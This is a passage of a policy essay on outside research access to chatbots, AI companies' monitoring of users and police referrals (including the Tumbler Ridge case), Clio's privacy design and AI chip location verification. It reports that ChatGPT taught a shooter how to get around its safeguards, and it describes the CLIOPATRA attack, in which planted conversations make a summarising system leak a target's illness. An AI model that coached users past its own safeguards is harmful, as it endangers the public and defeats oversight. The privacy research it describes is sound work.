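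Other chatbots may fall under the Act as part of a larger service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into X. These duties would not apply to a small standalone chatbot, even one popular with a vulnerable group such as teenagers with eating disorders. It is also unclear whether researchers could use Article 40 to inspect a model's parameters, since the article grants access to data.

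### When the researcher is a spy or a salesman

People with other aims would want the same access. A competitor could pose as a researcher to copy a model. Carlini's published research includes attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model or make a model reveal personal information from its training data, and a thief could send the same queries. A fraudster could claim safe harbour protection while looking for a way to mass-produce scam messages.

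In the best-known misuse of research access, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data in 2014 through a Facebook personality quiz presented as a research app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in 2015 but didn't notify the people affected until 2018. The scandal prompted an FTC investigation, and in 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

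Kogan didn't have to pass anything like the EU's vetting. His university post was real, so a check on his affiliation wouldn't have stopped him. But to pass the vetting, he would have had to hide a commercial client and explain why he needed data about millions of people who had never taken the quiz. A secure environment would also have made it much harder to give anyone a copy of the data.

*Tiered access* applies the strictest checks to people who want the most sensitive data. Anyone can query a chatbot, researchers with a suitable project can collect public posts in bulk, and only vetted researchers can see private records. This should stop most opportunists. However, the EU requires vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests but not of governments. A foreign university that works closely with its country's intelligence service could apply to study protest movements,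 and the regulator would have to spot the danger from the funding disclosure or the data requested.

### Who gets left out

Vetting favours established institutions. Goanta and Iamnitchi say that an application needs help from data protection officers, security specialists and lawyers, which few researchers can easily get. Two members of their team had even taken part in a pilot of the procedure. A freelance journalist can't apply for non-public data without joining a research organisation. Researchers comparing several platforms must apply separately for each one.

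This excludes some of the people most likely to notice a problem. A charity for migrant workers, for example, might be the first to hear that a chatbot tells domestic staff their employer may keep their passports. The charity could easily test this in a chat window, but it couldn't find out how many people had received the same advice.

It would be better to make the standards cheaper to meet than to lower them, because the people in the data need protection whoever the researcher is. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept strict safeguards for the same reason, even though they were rejected. Governments could fund shared secure environments and legal help, and universities could sponsor projects that charities propose. GESIS, a German social science institute, has started advising applicants.

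### Where outsiders matter most

Outside checkers add the most where neither the company nor the state has much reason to look, or where both would rather not know.

| Policy issue | Why the company may not look | Why the state may not look | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice in minority languages | Few paying customers | Few voters, and few officials who speak the language | Protected querying |
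| Bias for or against the ruling party | Fear of angering the government | Officials may benefit from it | Protected querying |
| Effects of AI answers on news sites | Keeping readers in the chatbot can be profitable | Governments shouldn't supervise the press | Non-public data on clicks and citations |
| A government's own use of chatbots | The government is a customer | It would be investigating itself | Procurement records and protection for sources |

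Biological weapons are at the other extreme, because governments already have a strong reason to look for this danger. Outsiders who come across a related flaw need a safe way to report it, but they don't need access to the classified tests.

Most of the issues in the table require much less access than that, and two require only a chat window. A legal and technical safe harbour would therefore help more people, and sooner, than wider access to private data. Developers could offer one without showing anyone users' conversations. An independent panel should settle disputes about whether someone acted in good faith, because a company is poorly placed to judge a person who has just caused it bad publicity.

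## Should AI companies monitor their users, and who may see the results?

Outside researchers can test a chatbot with their own questions, but only the company that runs it can see what other people ask. That company may be the only organisation able to notice that a customer is planning a shooting, but its logs also hold millions of private conversations about illness, debt and divorce. A company that never checked its logs would miss such a plan, so the harder questions are how much of the logs anyone should read and who should be told what they find.

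### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors its users. It first screens content with automated tools, including *classifiers*, programs that sort messages into categories such as "harmless" and "possible threat", and tools that compare uploads with known illegal files. When these tools flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context and review the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user (who may appeal) or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

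Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some worrying ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a Claude model's judgement of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role play on sensitive themes.

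How long a company keeps its logs affects what it can detect. Software can block a single dangerous request without storing it, but OpenAI points out that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. Deleting logs sooner leaves less user data for hackers to steal or courts to demand, but it also makes the company more likely to miss someone who plans misuse over a long period.

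| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads flagged chats | Trained reviewers with limited access | A small number of designated safety staff |
| Police | Told of an "imminent and credible risk" to others | Contacted about a Florida woman in 2026, after human review |
| Retention | Deleted chats normally go within 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Some trusted organisations have zero-retention agreements |
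| Business customers | Separate agreements cover their content | Usage research excludes them, but safety checks cover some API traffic |

Exempting businesses from monitoring protects material such as a law firm's client files, but a criminal can register a company to get the same exemption. An agreement to keep no logs makes sense only if the AI company has checked the customer first, much as a cloud provider might before renting out its chips.

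### One real case in 1,100 alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning violence. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be a real case.

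Human review removes most of the false alarms. If reviewers recognised 80% of the real planners and wrongly escalated 1% of the harmless users, they would refer 72 planners and 1,000 other people to the police. About one referral in 15 would involve a real planner. Staff would have to read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at ten minutes per person.

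The company could instead raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the most alarming conversations. Say it now catches 60% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else.

| Method | Planners found | Others flagged | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no review | 90 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Low threshold, then review | 72 | 1,000 | 28 |
| High threshold, no review | 60 | 1,000 | 40 |
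| High threshold, then review | 48 | 10 | 52 |

With a high threshold and review, most referrals are right and staff read about 1,000 innocent people's chats instead of 100,000, but more than half of the planners are missed. Real results would probably be worse than those in the last row, because the harmless conversations that a strict classifier still flags are the ones that look most like real plans, so reviewers would find them harder to clear.

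A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more cases. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced one that looks for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). It would be hard to do the same for planned violence, because an abusive image is illegal whatever the user intends, while the same question about a gun could come from someone planning a murder or someone writing a novel.

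### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* reports that some wanted to warn the authorities, but the company's leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account.

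On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead at the school, apparently from a self-inflicted gunshot (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026)).

OpenAI said that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity in 2025 did not meet its threshold for a referral to police, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It had kept the threshold high partly to protect privacy and partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

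The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI's staff had presumably seen other accounts with similar content whose owners never hurt anyone. But the ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which the company discovered only after the police named her (Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*). A company that bans someone without telling anybody may lose sight of that person just when the danger is growing.

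Later that month, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promising a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), the company also said it had already changed its rules so that the shooter's messages would now lead to a referral. The rules it published in April allow a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic.

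In September, an American journalist revealed some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), they showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

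The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without those documents, outsiders must rely heavily on the company's account of what its staff knew and the reasons for their decisions.

### Should companies report more people?

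OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it gave no breakdown. So the public can't tell whether referrals have risen since Tumbler Ridge, or how many led police to someone dangerous. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in 2027.

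A company's report to law enforcement can lead to a prosecution, as a 2026 case shows. In March, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). Police visited the woman and found that she had saved many threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026).

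The woman's screenshots mattered because they gave the police evidence from outside the chat. His lawyer said he didn't own any guns, so nobody can be sure he would have acted. Referrals can also be slow. The local sheriff's office received his chat logs in May, well after the deadline he had set in March. The logs left out ChatGPT's replies, so the officers couldn't see whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged him.

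Lawsuits push AI companies to report more users to the police. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025 is suing OpenAI. She claims that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A company that fails to report a murderer may face a claim like this, while someone who gets a needless visit from the police may never learn what caused it. Legal pressure alone could therefore lead companies to report more users than is useful.

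One privacy objection is that those visits can be dangerous if armed officers confront someone in a mental health crisis. Another is that if users expect ChatGPT to report them, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. Governments might also extend the reporting to other matters, such as protests.

Referrals also give the state information it would normally have to justify requesting. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires officials who request a user's data to have valid legal process, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. When OpenAI volunteers the data, the company itself decides whether disclosure is justified. Government requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations or other user material rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 (OpenAI, *Report on Government Requests for User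 Data*) to 146 in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*).

It still makes sense for the company to review conversations first, because the main alternative is to let the police search everyone's. But the company shouldn't be the only judge of its own threshold. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who works on risk policy at OpenAI, told a British public inquiry that experts on the company's legal team make the difficult decisions. A company's lawyers have to consider its liability as well as the danger to the public.

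An outside panel could check a random sample of the company's decisions under strict confidentiality. The sample should include cases the company chose not to refer to the police, since Tumbler Ridge was one of those. The company should also publish how many referrals it made and what the police found. These figures would help show whether a lower threshold for referral protects people or mostly sends officers to the homes of people who pose no threat.

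Some cases need a response stronger than a ban but milder than a police visit. OpenAI announced in April that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. A friend may be able to help someone who is angry or desperate but has no plan. This won't work if the user names nobody, or if the trusted contact is the person in danger.

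### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A company can learn a lot about how people use its chatbot without examining individuals. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this in 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and other software groups summaries with similar meanings. Clio discards any group that contains too few users or conversations. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

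An analyst using Clio might learn that many people want help with debugging code, but not who they are. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics. Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To measure privacy, the researchers checked 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after Claude summarised them, and the check found no such information in the final group descriptions. An AI model did both the summarising and the checking, so it could have missed the same private details twice, but it correctly classified 98% of a separate set of test examples.

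The system is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each chose questions to ask about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only grouped results. The Stanford team found that people handed consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic could object to results that endangered privacy, helped people misuse Claude, revealed company secrets or were inaccurate, but not merely because they were embarrassing.

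Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't identify any, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report less reassuring results in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations, then planted further conversations designed to make the system reveal a target's illness in its group descriptions. The attacker already knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom. In small samples, the attack worked on up to 65% of targets. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it worked on only 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Every illness it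 extracted in that test was correct.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know in advance which weeks or questions a study would cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers themselves, or people they know, might have that information. They want formal privacy guarantees, which set mathematical limits on what the results can reveal about anyone. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to apply to written descriptions. The risk to an ordinary user is probably small. It is greater for a politician whose symptoms have been in the newspapers, because someone might think the attack worth the effort.

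Grouping conversations, as Clio does, can't replace the search for dangerous individuals. Clio is designed to discard small groups, so one person planning an attack would not appear in the results. It also can't reliably identify what a user intends. It is much better at finding coordinated misuse. For example, it exposed a network of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules.

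When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to individual accounts. The privacy protections therefore depend on the operator's settings as well as the design. A government that obtained the software could run it on a messaging service's records with those protections off.

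Grouped results can be misused even when nobody can identify an individual. Clio can break down topics by language, and one such breakdown showed that people writing in Japanese or Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. A government could use the same feature to find out which linguistic minority was discussing independence, then send more police to its neighbourhoods. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk to groups and say that Clio doesn't support analysis by location.

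### When the suspicious user is a competitor

The methods that expose spam networks can also expose competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude to improve their own models. *Distillation* means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

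Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some accounts sent requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Many requests were variations on the same prompt, which would have looked innocent on its own.

The security argument is that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. If Claude can help with hacking but usually refuses, a model trained on its answers might help anyone who asks. This is plausible, but Anthropic's post includes no test of whether the three companies' models were less safe. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its work, and it used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports that it already supported. Its evidence for blaming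 each company came from its own logs and, in some cases, industry partners, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The investigation shows how much a company can learn about its competitors by monitoring its users. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax had broken the rules, but an honest customer that also builds AI products might reveal its plans to Anthropic in the same way.

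Anthropic shares technical indicators of copying with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. This helps because a network that one company bans can move to another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so banning its whole network would also cut off those customers.

Sharing such signals could also help the largest developers exclude smaller ones. Suppose a start-up sends one company's model thousands of similar questions to compare it with the start-up's own product. The company suspects copying and warns two competitors. All three close the start-up's accounts in the same week, and the start-up loses access to the best models without knowing why. Competition law generally restricts agreements among competitors to refuse a customer, but the start-up would struggle to prove there was one. Researchers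 testing for bias could prompt the same warning.

Developers can share what they need to detect copying without sharing much about their customers. A warning could list suspicious internet addresses and payment patterns but leave out the prompts, which might reveal what a competitor is building. Each company should then examine its own logs and decide for itself whether to exclude the customer. An excluded customer should get a reason and a chance to appeal to someone outside the company. The companies should keep a record of every warning for the competition authorities, who could check how many of the excluded customers were copying and how many were just potential competitors.

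## Who should know where AI chips are and who is using them?

Anthropic could ban the companies it accused of copying Claude, but a ban doesn't stop anyone who has enough AI chips from training their own model. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Smugglers have repeatedly got around these restrictions, in part because many chips pass through a chain of server makers, distributors and resellers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

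The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces the export restrictions, often loses track of chips once they leave the factory. Tao Burga of the think tank IFP writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where they end up.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Identifying the user takes a different tool, usually one that a cloud company operates.

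### What a signal's travel time can prove

To check a chip's location, a *landmark server* in a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Suppose the round trip took 12 milliseconds, or six each way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 6 × 200 = 1,200 km from the server. A cautious overseer would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because radio links are faster than fibre. The limit is then 6 × 300 = 1,800 km.

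If the server is in Singapore, a 12-millisecond reply proves that the chip isn't in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away. The chip could still be in Jakarta or Bangkok. Servers in other cities can narrow this down, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only for chips that replied in under a millisecond.

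A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. Ordinary networks also cause delays, because cables follow indirect routes and routers get busy, so a chip can fail the test even when it is where its owner says it is. If the system is secure, a distant chip can't pass.

Older methods of locating computers on the internet were less secure. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attacks on standard network tools that don't protect their timing measurements. An attacker could make some delays look shorter and others longer, and so appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place. Sending a chip a random number to sign prevents one of these tricks, replying early, because the chip can't sign the number before receiving it.

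Anyone who has the secret key can sign in the chip's place. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers can route location signals through other computers. A relay in Singapore would reply too slowly to fool the landmark server if it had to forward the number to a chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. But if the smugglers had extracted the chip's key, the relay could sign the number itself and reply at once.

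*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that people with physical access to a chip, such as smugglers, may be able to extract its key. The paper proposes identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small tests, Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It is unclear how well this would work with millions of chips and an attacker trying to imitate one of them.

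### Inspectors, sworn statements and timed signals

In September 2026, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research centre, published a comparison of ways to locate chips, based on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS all fell short on security, and some had other faults.

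The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. In every scenario, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. This result comes from a model rather than from real smuggling cases, and Feldgoise says signal timing still has serious limitations. He also thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling either method would deter.

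Companies could also swear that their chips are where they should be, an option that is not among the five categories CSET compared. Sworn statements cost almost nothing, and a false one could help a prosecutor, but a shell company set up to smuggle chips would sign one anyway.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | Meets CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Shows only where chips are on the day | Yes |
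| Signal timing | Lower per diverted chip found | Fails if someone extracts the key | Yes |
| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | The company can stage or fake the video | No |
| Sworn statement | Very low | Depends on the signer's honesty | Not assessed |

Signal timing can't track a chip that is switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS suggests using signal timing for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

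US authorities have also tracked chips in transit without telling the buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in shipments they thought were likely to be diverted. Tracking selected shipments affects fewer companies than a rule that covers every exported chip. But outsiders can't check how the authorities choose the shipments, or whether they ever track a company for some other reason.

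### How a fleet-management tool became an export check

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is an example of a tool that gained new purposes. Its users are companies that run many GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

In December 2025, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it was preparing a "customer-installed software agent" to monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory" (*Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the update would be optional. An Nvidia official said the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers could give an estimate of its location. Nvidia made the tool generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

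By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Its stated aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, neoclouds will have to provide location information for US government audits.

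According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to read telemetry from the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot change anything.

| What the tool collects | How | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Health and performance of each chip | Read-only telemetry | The customer, through Nvidia's cloud service |
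| Identity and configuration | Signed attestation, on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations | The customer, and BIS in an audit |
| Approximate location | Delay in reaching Nvidia's servers | The customer, and BIS in an audit |

Nvidia operates the service, so it may be able to see all of this, though it is unclear whether its staff routinely look at each customer's locations. Publishing the program's code lets customers check what data leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards.

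The software could estimate locations from the start, but who had to run it, and for whose benefit, later changed. A company that installed it in May to find overheating chips may now need it to keep doing business with its supplier, which leaves the company little real choice. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, as saying that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

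Smuggling is a good reason to check locations, so the new purpose may well be justified. But Nvidia added it without a law that defined who could use the data or for how long. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how auditors will verify locations. It also hasn't disclosed a penalty for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

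It is also unclear how much smuggling the tool will catch. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Smugglers are unlikely to install it on smuggled chips. It should help mainly by revealing customers who can't account for chips they bought, and Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites to check.

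### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty, though its text has changed several times. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before anybody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The technology would have to be feasible when the law took effect. Licence holders would also have to notify the government, which The Standard describes as reporting chips that they suspect have reached prohibited users.

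A later text from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) called for an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion or illegal access, what they would cost, and how to encourage companies to adopt them.

The final version is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. Allowing inventory monitoring could weaken the law, because CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough. If the Commerce Department accepted a customer's own list of its chips, the law would provide little more assurance than a sworn statement.

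CBO (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff to carry out the law, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These staff would have to write the rules, process licences, look for illegal exports and report to Congress. A team that small could not inspect many data centres, so BIS would depend heavily on reports from chipmakers or their customers.

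On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding the bill and two other chip measures to the final annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed to be included. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could still ask for changes.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, said that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review).

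Foster has an interest in showing that his bill can work, and he says Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But it told Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence product could indicate which country chips were in, which supports part of his account.

The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Estimating which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is much easier than catching someone who has taken a chip apart to steal its key. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that an earlier draft didn't say how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had compromised its secure area.

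Nvidia has also disputed the need for tracking. In October, it said that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of chip diversion, according to Infobae. The much higher estimates of smuggling could still be right, because most successful smuggling presumably stays hidden.

### Can a location check become a kill switch?

Nvidia's best-known objection is that governments shouldn't demand *backdoors* (hidden ways into a system) or *kill switches* (ways to disable a device remotely) in chips. It made this argument in an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

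David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post and compared such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The device scrambled phone calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. A researcher soon found a flaw that let users block the government's access, and the project failed within a few years. Reber argued that built-in access gives attackers a weakness to exploit and makes customers distrust the product.

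The comparison to the Clipper chip works poorly for location checks based on signal timing. Someone with a Clipper key could listen to private calls, but if a chip's location key has no other use, someone who steals it can only lie about where that chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that timing requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Still, any program that communicates with outside servers can have flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that mandatory location checks would add vulnerabilities to the systems that run on these chips.

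Under one clause of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause doesn't ban these mechanisms, so it leaves companies free to add them and lawmakers free to require them later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act* but describes it as an explicit ban.

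Foreign customers may not care much about the distinction. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether verification features could give the US access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that they could. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even if companies have good commercial reasons to locate chips, a government mandate would make American technology look controlled by Washington. That could push buyers towards other suppliers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but a foreign ministry could reasonably worry about what a later software update might do.

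Foster's plans give them some reason to worry. In 2025, he told Reuters that he wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking rule. He now intends to propose a licence requirement for operating advanced chips next year. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae.

Licensing would do far more than tracking to stop smuggling. A location check can reveal that a chip is in Shenzhen, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. A chip that needed a licence to run would be nearly useless to a smuggler without one, unless someone found a way around the licence check.

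It would also give whoever issues the licences power over legitimate users. Suppose licences last 30 days, and the US is in a trade dispute with a country whose hospitals run their diagnostic software on Nvidia chips. Washington could disable those chips just by delaying the renewal of their licences. Someone who hacked the licensing system might be able to stop data centres in many countries at once. Requiring several parties to approve a refusal, perhaps by sharing control of the keys, would reduce the danger but slow the response to smuggling.

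Nvidia's Clipper Chip argument is much more persuasive against licensing than against location checks based on signal timing, so Congress should treat licensing as a separate decision rather than as a technical upgrade to those checks.

### Who is renting the chips?

Even perfect location verification would not detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports in November 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Those chips could have been in the locations their export licences specified.

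Cloud companies can look for such customers through *know-your-customer checks*, like those banks run. Before renting out a large cluster, a cloud company can ask for proof of the customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns the customer's business, and ask who else will use the chips. It can then compare the answers with the customer's payments and activity. It already measures usage for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, so it doesn't need a kill switch in the chip.

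Customers can conceal their identities by using intermediaries, though. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Chinese-linked users have done this. A provider may see only, for example, a start-up in Singapore with a local director and a valid credit card.

The US government tightened its rules on AI chip exports in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, suppliers now need a licence to export covered chips if they know that a data centre will provide computing capacity above a threshold, or capacity for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

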